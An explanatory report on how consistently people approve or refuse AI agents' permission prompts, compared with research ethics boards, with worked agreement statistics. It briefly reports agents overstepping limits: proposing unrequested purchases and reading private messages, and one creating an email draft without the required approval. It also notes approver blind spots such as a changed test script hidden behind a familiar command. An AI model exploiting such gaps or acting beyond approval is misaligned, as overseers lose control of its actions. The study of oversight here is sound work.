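# How consistently people approve or refuse the actions of AI agents

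## What human approvers of AI agent actions are asked to do

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions as well as writing text. The user gives it a goal, and the agent chooses a step, runs it and reads the result before choosing the next. Some steps, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment, have effects outside the conversation. Before taking such a step, many agents stop and show a permission prompt, which describes the proposed action and lets a person allow or refuse it. That person is called the approver and is usually the user who set the task.

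*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which the share of developers using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. It is less clear whether two approvers would give the same approval prompt the same answer, or whether that answer would be right. Researchers have studied a similar problem for much longer in ethics boards, the committees that must approve research on people before it starts.

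### From a request to a permission prompt

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in a web application. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. It first lists, searches and reads files, which it can do without asking. It then edits the faulty file with the programmer's permission. To check the fix, it proposes running the project's tests and waits for the programmer's decision.

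Anthropic's documentation shows a short approval prompt with a title, the description "Run the test suite", the command (`npm test`), a line noting that the command requires approval, and four options. "Yes" runs the command once. "Yes, and don't ask again" also saves a rule, so later commands beginning with `npm test` run in that project without a prompt, including in future sessions. Another option approves the command and hands later actions to an automated check. "No" refuses the command. If the programmer types a reason for refusing, the agent receives it and keeps working; otherwise, its turn ends.

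Other products require approval for different actions. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, needs approval for actions such as leaving the sandbox (the fenced-off part of the machine where the agent works), using the network, and running commands outside a trusted set.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 adults from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The prompts described each action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or sum of money involved. Eleven actions served the tasks the user had set. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task called for. For example, the agent proposed to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

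In 2026, automated checks took over many routine approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent at OpenAI that approves or refuses requests to leave the sandbox, so sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often. Anthropic made a comparable check the default in Claude Code that August, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). As a result, people are asked to make fewer decisions, and the ones they do make are more likely to be consequential.

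### What the approver can and cannot see

A person asked to approve `npm test` sees only the command and a description. The command runs whatever test script the project's settings specify, but the prompt does not show that script, so it looks the same even if the agent has just changed it. Reviewing the finished code later may not reveal what happened either. Wu and colleagues point out that running a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose secrets, without leaving any trace in the code the agent delivers.

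Practitioners are at least partly aware of this gap. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who work with such agents and then surveyed 115. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood the agent's behaviour, yet 62.6% doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed. One interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what they expected. Another, whose agent delegates work to further agents, said those agents' instructions were impossible to see.

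Approvers also differ in how much of the visible part of a request they read. Among the 107 respondents who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they skim. Some look mainly at the file the prompt names and others at the command or the title, so two people can base their answers to the same prompt on different parts of it.

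Some actions never reach the approver. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Four relied on step-by-step approval at least some of the time. But the Claude chatbot, with a permission set to "Needs approval", created an email draft without asking, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, gave users no chance to approve or refuse its actions there.

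### Ethics boards

An ethics board reads a plan for research on people and decides whether the research may begin. In the United States, where it is called an institutional review board (IRB), the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) authorizes it to approve a study, require changes or disapprove it. Unless the review is expedited, a majority of the members must be present at a meeting, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific, and a majority of those present must vote to approve the study. The code's section on *IRB membership* (2020) requires at least five members with varying backgrounds.

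In Britain they are called research ethics committees, and the Health Research Authority and its counterparts in the devolved nations coordinate 84 of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes how the English committees worked at the time. A committee had up to eighteen members, some professionals in medicine or medical research and some lay people, and considered about six studies in a monthly four-hour meeting. Members read the application form and the information sheets and consent forms for participants, and could question the researchers. Lay people make up at least a third of a health service committee, according to the Medical Research Council's *Understanding health research*, which also warns applicants that the committee may not include a specialist in the applicant's field.

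The committee normally gives one of three opinions. A favourable opinion lets the study go ahead, and an unfavourable one rejects it. The most common is a provisional opinion, which comes with a list of changes or clarifications that the researchers must supply before the committee gives its final answer.

People who approve AI agents' actions, like research ethics boards, must judge a proposed act before it happens, from an incomplete description and under standards that leave much to their discretion. English boards consider ten domains, including the fair selection of participants and a favourable balance of risk and benefit, but no formula determines when that balance is favourable. Trace and Kolstoe discuss a trial of transfusion practices in premature babies that enrolled babies unless their families opted out. Of the twelve boards that reviewed it, nine eventually gave a favourable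 opinion and three held that opt-out consent was ethically invalid, with no obvious authority to settle which group was wrong.

Permission prompts raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Yan distinguishes whether the task authorised an action from whether the particular user wants the agent to take that kind of action without asking, and these two standards can conflict. Booking an airport ride that the user requested is authorised, but a cautious user may still prefer the agent to check before spending money.

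The comparison has limits. A board decides as a group, and the Health Research Authority's form for lead reviewers states that the review should reflect the whole committee's opinion, whatever its preparer thought. Each English study got about 45 minutes on the agenda. In Yan's experiment, the participants who ruled on all 18 actions worked alone and spent 142 seconds in total, or roughly eight seconds per action. A board also writes minutes, while an approver who presses Yes records no reasons. The provisional opinion is roughly comparable to a refusal with a comment, since the proposer learns from either what would have to change.

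### Agreement, repeat agreement and accuracy

Researchers can test whether two approvers agree by showing both the same action and comparing their verdicts. When Yan's agent proposed to read the user's private messages, 12 of the 34 people who judged every action allowed it and 22 refused. Two of those people picked at random would have given the same verdict a little more than half the time.

Repeat agreement is whether a single approver gives the same verdict when they see the same case again later. Someone who lets an agent delete an old timesheet on Monday and refuses the identical request on Thursday has failed this test, whichever answer was better. This can happen without a change of opinion, because the approver may pay more attention on one day than on the other. A third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Yan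 applied the same test to software by having a language model sort tools ten times by the kind of action they perform. Its labels varied between runs for 5 of 10 difficult tools and for none of 10 clear ones.

Accuracy is whether the verdict was right, and measuring it requires cases with a known answer. In Yan's simulated day, the agent proposed to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Of 34 approvers, 30 said yes. The approvers largely agreed with one another, but those 30 were wrong by the standard of task authorisation. One can fairly object that the call was harmless and that many users would have welcomed it.

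In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent and were at some point asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded test, meaning that the organisers planted the bad request among ordinary ones and made sure that approving it would run nothing harmful. Only 143 testers refused, so the catch rate, the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that approvers refuse, was 13.6%. Yet any two testers picked at random would have given the same verdict about three times in four, nearly always because both had approved, which shows that people can agree and all be wrong. The catch rate is weak evidence of how programmers treat their own machines, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was making the case for its automated check.

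Approvers can be consistent without being right. Those who press Yes every time agree perfectly with one another and never contradict their earlier verdicts, but they also never stop a bad action. Frequent disagreement does prove frequent error when the cases have a right answer, because whenever two approvers disagree, one of them must be wrong. If a case has no right answer, approvers may disagree only because they want different things from their agents.

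### Why inconsistency matters

When reviewers decide inconsistently, some people are protected less than others. Trace and Kolstoe raise this concern about research participants, who may face different treatment depending on which board reviewed the study. They add that researchers are quick to complain when their projects seem to suffer for arbitrary reasons. When an agent proposes an action, the people at risk often have no part in the decision. A customer whose records are in a company's database depends on whichever employee reviews the agent's request to open them.

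Asking more than one person also makes approval more likely when a single yes is enough, even if most people would refuse. About 65% of Yan's step-by-step approvers refused the proposal to read private messages. If an agent put it to three such people independently and needed only one yes, all three would refuse about 27% of the time, and the action would go through the other 73%.

Software may treat a person's decision as settled even when it could easily have gone the other way, which makes it poor evidence of what the user or organisation wants. Choosing "Don't ask again", for example, turns one answer into a standing rule. Michael and Roesner found two proposed permission systems that revise their rules based on what the user allows or refuses, and neither lets the user prevent or undo the revision. Salerno and colleagues advise designers against reading repeated approvals as stable preferences,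 since fatigue could produce the same pattern. There is often little to check the approvals against afterwards. Only 41 of the 203 developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

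## Choosing a measure of agreement, with a worked example

Suppose two approvers each refuse a random 10% of an agent's requests, without reading them, and allow the rest. They will still agree 82% of the time on average, because both will allow 81% of the requests and both will refuse 1%. Statisticians therefore compare the agreement they observe with an estimate of what chance would produce. They disagree about how to make that estimate. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) wrote in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* that the many rival measures leave investigators "easily confused not knowing which to choose."

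The choice of measure can greatly change the agreement score. In one small study of English ethics boards, the same verdicts score 0.29 on one common measure and 0.71 on another. The study's table of results is short enough to work through by hand.

### Three boards and eighteen applications

Most earlier British evidence came from researchers who had sent a single project to many boards and then written about it, usually in frustration. Angell, Sutton and colleagues (2006), in *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee Decision-Making*, instead had three boards covering Leicestershire, Northamptonshire and Rutland judge the same 18 applications between February 2004 and February 2005. Emma Angell, the boards' administrator, chose applications from both new and experienced applicants. The studies included interventions in patients' care, measurement-only studies and qualitative research.

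Each application had a lead board, whose decision letter went to the applicant. The other two boards received the same application as a dummy, unlabelled and mixed in with the real applications for a meeting, and wrote decision letters that were not sent. Each board led on six applications and judged twelve dummies. The members had consented to the project and may sometimes have guessed which applications were dummies.

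Besides the three usual opinions, a board could rule that an application fell outside its remit. The 18 applications produced these combinations:

| Verdicts of the three boards | Applications | Agreeing pairs in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three provisional | 10 | 3 |
| Two provisional, one favourable | 1 | 3 (counting favourable as provisional) |
| Three unfavourable | 1 | 3 |
| Two provisional, one unfavourable | 3 | 1 |
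| Two provisional, one outside remit | 1 | 1 |
| One provisional, two unfavourable | 1 | 1 |
| One provisional, one unfavourable, one outside remit | 1 | 0 |

All three boards gave the same verdict on 11 applications. Before calculating kappa, Angell and colleagues grouped the only favourable verdict with the provisional ones, which raised the number of unanimous applications to 12. This grouping is debatable, since only a favourable opinion is an approval, but keeping the two apart would lower kappa only modestly, from 0.29 to 0.24.

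The paper acknowledges that it covers one region and that the extra work for the boards kept the sample small. It lists Angell's job with the boards as a conflict of interest. The boards agreed on five of the six measurement studies but only two of the five studies that intervened in care. With so few studies of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Pairwise agreement and kappa

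Three verdicts on one application make three pairs, so 18 applications make 54. The twelve unanimous applications give 36 agreeing pairs, the five that split two to one give five more, and the last, whose three verdicts all differ, gives none. Pairwise agreement is therefore 41/54, or 0.76.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives the general formula. If r reviewers judge every case, and rₖ of them give a case verdict k, the agreement on that case is

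Σ rₖ(rₖ − 1) / r(r − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. Pairwise agreement is the average over all cases. It estimates how often a second reviewer would give the same answer as the first, which is often what a user or an organisation most wants to know.

Kappa asks how much of that agreement goes beyond chance. Of the 54 verdicts, 43 were provisional (79.6%), nine unfavourable (16.7%) and two outside remit (3.7%). If boards handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, two of them would agree with probability

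0.796² + 0.167² + 0.037² = 0.66

Kappa then divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.759 − 0.663) / (1 − 0.663) = 0.285

The published figure is 0.286. So the boards achieved a little under 30% of the agreement that chance left available.

This version of kappa, introduced by Joseph Fleiss in 1971, handles any number of reviewers and pools their verdicts to estimate chance agreement. Jacob Cohen's original of 1960 compares two reviewers and estimates chance agreement from each one's own proportions of verdicts. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) explains that the two versions give the same value when one reviewer uses each verdict as often as the other does. For the ethics boards, they give rather different results. The first and third boards agreed on 13 of the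 18 applications, as did the second and third, but Cohen's kappa is 0.15 for the first pair and 0.32 for the second. The first board gave 16 provisional verdicts and the second gave 14, so chance alone would have produced more agreement in the first pair.

Kappa also depends heavily on the few cases in which reviewers agree on the rarer verdict. Only one application received an unfavourable verdict from all three boards. Without it, pairwise agreement barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.75, but kappa falls from 0.29 to 0.07. The published 95% interval for kappa is accordingly wide, from −0.06 to 0.73, so the study is compatible with anything from agreement no better than chance to fairly good agreement.

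### Why AC1 gives 0.71 for the same verdicts

Gwet thought kappa misestimates chance agreement when one verdict dominates. In Gwet's account, reviewers agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and they guess only on some cases. With two possible verdicts, a guess matches the other reviewer's verdict half the time. Nobody can observe how often reviewers guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the verdicts are split. If p is the share of one verdict, the estimated rate of guessing is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when all verdicts are identical and 1 when they split evenly. Chance agreement is half that rate.

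With q possible verdicts, where pₖ is the share of verdict k, the formula becomes

chance = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (q − 1)

For the ethics boards this is (0.162 + 0.139 + 0.036) / 2, or 0.17. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa:

AC1 = (0.759 − 0.168) / (1 − 0.168) = 0.71

Both measures start from the same 41 agreeing pairs, but their estimates of chance agreement differ because four verdicts in five were provisional. In kappa's formula, that makes agreement easy to reach by luck, so chance agreement is 0.66, while in the formula for Gwet's AC1 it is a sign that the boards were mostly not guessing, so chance agreement is only 0.17. AC1 is also much steadier here, and would still be 0.70 without the application that all three boards turned down.

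Gwet supports AC1 with an example in which two raters sort 125 people by whether they have a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, and they differ on the other seven. They agree 94.4% of the time, but kappa is slightly below zero, while AC1 is 0.94. In simulations where 95% of cases had the trait and both raters guessed 5% of the time, kappa was 32% to 39% too low on average. AC1 was within 1% of the true value.

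However, the design of those simulations favours AC1, because the simulated raters either knew the right answer or guessed at random. An approver who always presses Yes out of habit does neither. Two such approvers would get a perfect AC1 of 1, because the formula assumes that nobody guessed when all the verdicts are identical. Their kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero), which is at least a warning that the data can't show whether they agree more than they would by chance.

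AC1 also depends on how many verdicts the analyst distinguishes. If the analyst merges "unfavourable" and "outside remit" into a single "no", the boards agree slightly more often, on 42 of 54 pairs, and kappa rises to 0.32. But AC1 drops to 0.67, because a guess is more likely to match when there are fewer options.

### When nearly every request is approved

The right measure of agreement for permission prompts depends on the aim, so *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), a paper on agreement in clinical research, goes too far when it concludes that AC1 is always the appropriate choice. Suppose Gwet's two raters are approvers and the 125 people are requests from an agent. One approver refuses two requests, the other refuses five, and no request is refused by both. For predicting what a second approver would say to an ordinary request, 94% agreement is a fair answer and kappa is misleadingly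 low. But kappa is closer to the truth if the aim is to find out whether approvers stop the same bad actions, since these two approvers' refusals don't overlap.

Looking at one type of verdict at a time shows this more directly. Gwet traces the approach to a 1971 paper by Richard Light. A simple version is to take every refusal and count how often another reviewer refused the same case. The ethics boards' nine unfavourable verdicts allow 18 comparisons with another board, and the other board was also unfavourable in eight of them, or 44%. For provisional verdicts the figure is 86%. An applicant turned down by one board would therefore have had a slightly better than even chance of a different answer from another. The 44% depends heavily on one application, which all three boards rejected and which accounts for six of the eight matches.

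When approvals dominate, the most useful measures to report together are pairwise agreement, AC1 and agreement on refusals, along with the number of refusals. Researchers should add kappa if there are enough refusals to support it, but should not report it alone. They should also choose their main measure before they see the verdicts. The same table can give 0.29 or 0.71 depending on the measure, so someone who chooses afterwards can make the same boards look erratic or dependable.

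Kappa is also hard to compare across products or workplaces because, as Banerjee and colleagues note, the same reviewers can score differently on two sets of cases simply because the mix of cases differs. For example, in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, Landis and Koch (1977) reanalysed the diagnoses that two neurologists gave to patients with suspected multiple sclerosis. The neurologists sorted 69 patients in New Orleans into four diagnostic classes and agreed on only 48% of them. Their kappa works out at 0.30, about the same as the ethics boards', although the boards agreed on 76% of pairs. The neurologists spread their diagnoses over all four classes, so they would have agreed by chance much less often than the boards.

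### Missing verdicts and ordered scales

The formulas above need every reviewer to judge every case. People who approve agent actions rarely work that way. One may be on leave, another may see only the requests from one team, and a third may pass a request to somebody else. Krippendorff's alpha, which the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed for content analysis, can handle such gaps. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in terms of disagreement:

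alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Thirteen of the boards' 54 pairs of verdicts disagree, so observed disagreement is 0.241. Expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 54, without replacement, would differ, which is 0.343. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.241/0.343, or 0.30. When no verdicts are missing and the categories have no order, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss's kappa, and the small difference shrinks as the number of verdicts grows.

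A board that rules an application outside its remit has arguably given no opinion on whether the research is ethical. With alpha, an analyst can treat the two verdicts of this kind as missing and keep the other boards' opinions on the same applications. Doing so raises alpha from 0.30 to 0.34.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as smaller than others when verdicts have a natural order. A favourable opinion is nearer to a provisional one than to an unfavourable one, and no application in the study received both a favourable and an unfavourable verdict. If we keep "favourable" as a separate category, leave out the two remit verdicts, score the three remaining opinions 0, 1 and 2, and weight each disagreement by the square of the difference in scores, alpha is 0.33. It is 0.29 if we treat the same opinions as unordered.

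Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, works on the same principle. Banerjee and colleagues note that researchers must set its weights before they collect the data. For agent actions, the right weights are not obvious. "Yes" and "Yes, and don't ask again" both let the command run, so one could treat a disagreement between them as minor, but an organisation that worries about standing permissions might reasonably treat it as serious.

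Lopsided verdicts are a problem for alpha too. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge AI-written answers, including 300 on subjects such as financial advice, each in six languages. They checked whether each model gave the same verdict in every language. On whether an answer was a refusal, Command-A's verdicts agreed across languages 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. Gemini's verdicts agreed 99.88% of the time, and its alpha was 0.86. GPT-4o-Mini gave every answer the same verdict, so its alpha could not be calculated.

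A single stray verdict among 1,800 would produce exactly Command-A's figures, odd as they look. When a reviewer uses a verdict only once, that verdict has no match, and alpha comes out no better than chance. Gemini must have identified a few refusals and mostly identified the same ones in translation. Because one verdict can affect alpha this much, Vishnubhotla and colleagues also report the percentage of matching verdicts, and trust a result only when both are high.

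### Agreement on reasons

Two boards that both answer "provisional" may want different changes. A follow-up to the study of the three boards, *Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007), compared the issues raised in the 54 decision letters. Informed consent came up most often, followed by the scientific design and the care of participants. The problems and recommended remedies varied from letter to letter. The 76% agreement on verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a researcher who satisfied one board would have satisfied the next.

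The same can happen with an agent. Two people refuse a payment, one because the amount looks wrong and the other because the recipient is a stranger. If the agent corrects the amount and asks again, only the first is likely to say yes.

Reasons are harder to score than verdicts, since each reviewer may give several or none. It is better to compare two reviewers only on the reasons that at least one of them raised. On a list of every possible reason, most of their agreement would come from reasons that neither mentioned. Suppose the list has 20 reasons and each reviewer raises three, with none in common. They match on 14 of the 20, or 70%, but share none of the six that were raised. Trace and Kolstoe propose a similar score for ethics boards, dividing the number of leading themes in an exercise by the total number of themes identified. Alpha has a version for cases with several labels each,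 and the Annenberg School for Communication's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers software for it.

### "Slight", "fair" and "poor"

Angell and colleagues describe their kappa of 0.286 as "slight". On the best-known scale of such labels, from Landis and Koch, "slight" stops at 0.20 and 0.286 is "fair". Banerjee and colleagues give another scale, on which anything below about 0.40 is "poor". The right label is even less certain because the interval around the kappa runs from −0.06 to 0.73, which spans Landis and Koch's labels from "poor" to "substantial".

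Landis and Koch called the divisions between their labels "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis example. The labels also don't account for how unevenly the verdicts split between approval and refusal, or how serious a disagreement would be. A kappa of 0.5 might be tolerable for requests to rename a file but alarming for requests to delete a customer database.

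Numerical cut-offs have a similar weakness. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* quotes Krippendorff's advice that it is customary to require an alpha of at least 0.800, with 0.667 as the lowest limit for tentative conclusions. That advice came from content analysis, where researchers use coded texts as data. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested whether the 0.8 threshold suits computational linguistics, because that field uses hand-coded data quite differently. Approving an agent's actions is even less like content analysis, so using the threshold there needs its own justification. Applying these cut-offs to AC1 would be worse, because the boards' AC1 of 0.71 would pass the 0.667 limit even though their alpha of 0.30 is far below it.

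### Which figures to report together

For the three ethics boards, a compact report would look like this:

| Figure | Result | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 0.76 (41 of 54 pairs) | 0.59 to 0.92 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | −0.06 to 0.73 (published) |
| AC1 | 0.71 | 0.49 to 0.93 |
| Share of each verdict | 80% provisional, 17% unfavourable, 4% outside remit | |
| Agreement on unfavourable verdicts | 44% (8 of 18 comparisons) | too few to estimate |

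One chance-corrected figure is enough if the researchers choose it in advance and explain why. Alpha can replace kappa when some verdicts are missing or the verdict categories are ordered.

The share of each verdict is the easiest item to leave out, but readers can't interpret the rest without it. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* describes a panel that reviewed whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases. If they had called 80% of the operations appropriate, chance alone would have given 68% agreement, so some pairs might have done worse than chance. The review did not give the actual percentage, so readers couldn't tell whether any had. Breaking the shares down by reviewer also helps, because the pooled figures hide the fact that the third ethics board gave five unfavourable verdicts while the others gave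 two each.

The intervals for pairwise agreement and AC1 are based on how much agreement varied across the 18 applications, using Gwet's variance formula for AC1. Another method, the jackknife, recalculates the measure with each case left out in turn. With so few cases, all of these methods give only approximate intervals. Banerjee and colleagues cite a rule that, for an interval around a weighted kappa, the number of cases should be at least 16 times the square of the number of possible verdicts. That is 64 cases for a choice between allowing and refusing, and 144 for three verdicts.

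Gwet's intervals also treat the reviewers as fixed. They account for how much agreement among these three boards might vary with other applications, but not for how it might differ with three other boards. A company that tests five of its employees on 200 requests can get a narrow interval and still know little about how the rest of its staff would answer.

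## How differently ethics boards rule on the same protocol

When several ethics boards review the same research plan, or protocol, they usually agree that it needs changes but ask for different ones. Less often, some boards approve a protocol that others reject. In *Differences between research ethics committees*, Edwards, Stone and Swift (2007) found 26 articles from Europe and the United States that reported discrepancies between boards, but only five of them described such a split.

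Those articles are not a fair sample. Researchers whose study is easily approved by a dozen boards have little reason to write about it, so much of this literature comes from frustrated applicants. Angell and colleagues avoided that problem by choosing 18 applications to compare three boards, which all gave the same verdict on 11 of them. Other researchers have sent a single protocol to many more boards, sometimes without telling the boards they were being studied.

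### Three flawed protocols

In a study published in 1982, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent three protocols to 32 boards at major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards reviewed them. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. Like a seeded test, the study therefore had something close to a right answer, which few other studies of boards have.

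According to the National Academies' summary, *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, the boards' judgments varied and "a substantial number approved the flawed designs", but the boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently. The approvals therefore probably concern the science alone, and don't show that many boards would have let these studies begin as written. Boards could tell that a consent form was inadequate, but they did not consistently find the same deficiencies in it.

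The chair of one participating board objected that judging scientific design was not a board's responsibility. If the chair is right, a board that approved a badly designed study made no mistake, because it was applying a narrower standard. But a badly designed study exposes people to risk without producing useful knowledge, so it is hard to judge whether a study is ethical without judging its design.

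A decade later, it was still unsettled whether ethics boards should judge a study's science. Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues disagreed about it among themselves in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (1993), which they wrote as members of the American Psychological Association's committee on research standards. They also observed that medical school boards were likely to criticise a study's science more than boards in liberal arts colleges did. Boards that differ in this way have different ideas of their job, and an authority can settle the difference by rule. In England, the Health Research Authority has done so by including scientific design in the first of the ten domains that its boards must consider.

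### The Shared Ethical Debate exercises

The Health Research Authority also compares its boards directly, in exercises it calls Shared Ethical Debate. These began as discussions of a single ethical question. In the later version, the Authority gets researchers' permission to reuse a real application that has already received its final opinion, then sends it to about twenty boards. Each board reviews the application at a meeting and sends its minutes, including its decision, to a coordinator who compares them. The boards then see the results, which the Authority also uses to plan training and guidance.

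Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes from exercises 19 and 20. In exercise 19, 15 boards reviewed an application for a placebo-controlled trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. Two boards picked at random would have agreed slightly less than half the time (51 of 105 possible pairs).

The boards differed even more in what they discussed. Trace and Kolstoe sorted the boards' comments into 130 themes. Only eight themes came up at more than half the boards and 24 at more than a third, and on average fewer than three boards raised each theme. Fourteen boards commented on the trial's objectives and outcomes, and ten on worsening infections or side effects. Five wanted evidence that the medicines regulator had approved the herbs, although the researchers had put effort into finding a consistent and regulated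 supply.

Many of the rarer themes were administrative, and 37 of them concerned the participant information sheet, so counting themes overstates how much the boards disagreed on serious matters. But the minutes do not make clear why six boards rejected the trial when nine others gave it a provisional opinion.

In Exercise 20, boards reviewed a study of whether a "safer sleep box" was practical for newborn babies who sleep beside their parents. Fifteen boards gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one, so 61% of pairs of boards agreed. The boards that rejected the study cited safety or the inclusion of vulnerable mothers, but some other boards thought the research needed to include those mothers. The minutes contained 87 themes, and 19 of the 20 boards commented on how families would use the box. With so few boards, the difference between six rejections in 15 and five in 20 could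 easily be due to chance.

The exercises differed from a normal review in two ways that probably affected the verdicts. The boards knew they were taking part in an exercise, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some overcompensated by making extra comments while others said surprisingly little. The boards also could not question the researchers. Trace and Kolstoe cite an earlier study in which researchers who attended the meeting were more likely to receive a provisional opinion than an unfavourable one. Some of the 11 rejections might therefore have been provisional opinions in a real review.

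Kappa, the chance-corrected measure, is useless for an exercise of this kind. With only one protocol, the estimate of chance agreement comes from the same handful of verdicts as the observed agreement. For n boards, Fleiss's kappa then works out at

kappa = −1 / (n − 1)

however the boards split, unless they are unanimous, in which case it is undefined. For exercise 19 it is −0.07, and it would still be −0.07 if 14 boards had agreed and one had not. Sending one protocol to many boards gives a good estimate of how they divide on that protocol. To find out whether boards agree more than chance would produce, researchers need several protocols, as Angell and colleagues had.

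### A transfusion trial in disguise

Gale and colleagues did not tell the 12 English boards reviewing their transfusion trial in premature babies that the boards' responses would be compared. They wanted to see how the boards would react to four features of the design: the use of electronic patient records to find babies, assign them to a treatment and collect the data; an information sheet only two pages long; a mention in that sheet that taking part might itself bring a benefit; and opt-out consent, which meant babies were enrolled unless their families declined. The team defended these four features but was prepared to change anything else a board objected to. A researcher attended six of the meetings and was available by telephone for the other six.

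At first, one board approved the trial, one rejected it and ten asked for a written response. After reading the responses, eight of those ten approved it and two rejected it. The table lists these verdicts alongside those from the two exercises.

| Protocol | Boards | Verdicts | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine (exercise 19) | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% |
| Sleep box (exercise 20) | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% |
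| Transfusion trial, first response | 12 | 1 favourable, 10 asked for a response, 1 unfavourable | 68% |
| Transfusion trial, final opinion | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% |

Agreement on the transfusion trial fell once the boards had to decide. Ten boards had given the same first answer, but two of them turned out to disagree with the other eight. Boards that disagree can give the same verdict at first by asking for more information. Studies that count only first opinions can therefore overstate agreement, including the study by Angell and colleagues, in which four in five of the boards' verdicts were provisional.

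The correspondence settled a good deal. No board queried the use of electronic records. Only one board questioned the short information sheet, and it later accepted the argument for it. Nine boards worried that families might read the statement on the benefits of taking part as pressure, and eight of them accepted new wording.

Opt-out consent was harder to resolve. All 12 boards mentioned it, and eight discussed whether it was acceptable in principle. The three boards that rejected the trial all considered opt-out consent ethically invalid, and two of them thought it inappropriate for any randomised trial. Most applicants who met this objection would probably have agreed to ask families for consent in the usual way, and the three boards might then have approved. The researchers refused to compromise, which exposed a real disagreement but also made the final verdicts more divided than they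 would be on an ordinary application.

None of the three protocols was routine. Trace and Kolstoe call the herbal medicine trial particularly contentious and warn that consistency probably depends on the study under review. English boards would therefore probably agree more often on typical applications than the table shows. People who have worked with the results of these exercises think that verdicts have become more consistent over the years but that the reasons behind them still vary widely. Exercises 19 and 20 can't show whether verdicts have become more consistent, because each used a different study.

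### Scoring the reasons

To measure how much the boards' reasons varied, Trace and Kolstoe defined a "top theme" as one that more than half the boards in an exercise had discussed. A board's consistency score is the fraction of the themes it raised that were top themes.

The average score was 0.23 for the herbal medicine trial, 0.35 for the sleep box and 0.32 for the transfusion trial. This means that between two-thirds and three-quarters of the themes a typical board raised were ones that most other boards had not. Only one score in the three exercises exceeded 0.5. The lowest was 0.14, from two boards in the herbal medicine exercise that each raised 35 themes, of which five were top themes.

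The score is a limited measure of a board's quality. In the transfusion trial, the highest-scoring board, at 0.60, raised ten themes, including six of the seven top themes. Another board raised all seven top themes and 22 others, and scored 0.24. Its score was low because of the 22 others, even though it missed nothing that its peers widely considered important. Those extra themes may have been trivial, or may have included a problem that every other board overlooked.

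The score also doesn't distinguish support from objection, because Trace and Kolstoe counted positive, neutral and negative comments alike. If two boards had taken opposite views on including vulnerable mothers in the sleep box study, they would have raised the same theme and so counted as consistent.

Trace and Kolstoe found significantly lower scores for the herbal medicine trial than for the other two studies. But four of the 14 top themes for the sleep box came from exactly half the boards, so they do not meet the stated definition. Without them, the sleep box average would fall from 0.35 to roughly 0.27, much closer to the herbal medicine trial's 0.23. Counting themes raised by exactly half the boards could not have increased the herbal medicine scores, because 15 boards reviewed that trial and an odd number can't be split in half.

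Trace and Kolstoe think comparing boards within one exercise is more useful than comparing them across exercises. They suggest that a board whose score is far from the others' may need training or mentoring. Someone should read that board's minutes first, since a low score could come from careful work.

### Trials that every board approved

A trial that runs at many hospitals often needs approval from a board at each, so researchers can compare the boards' decisions without setting up a separate study. These comparisons include hardly any rejections, partly because a hospital whose board refuses a trial may never become one of its sites. The differences are in the conditions that boards attach to their approval.

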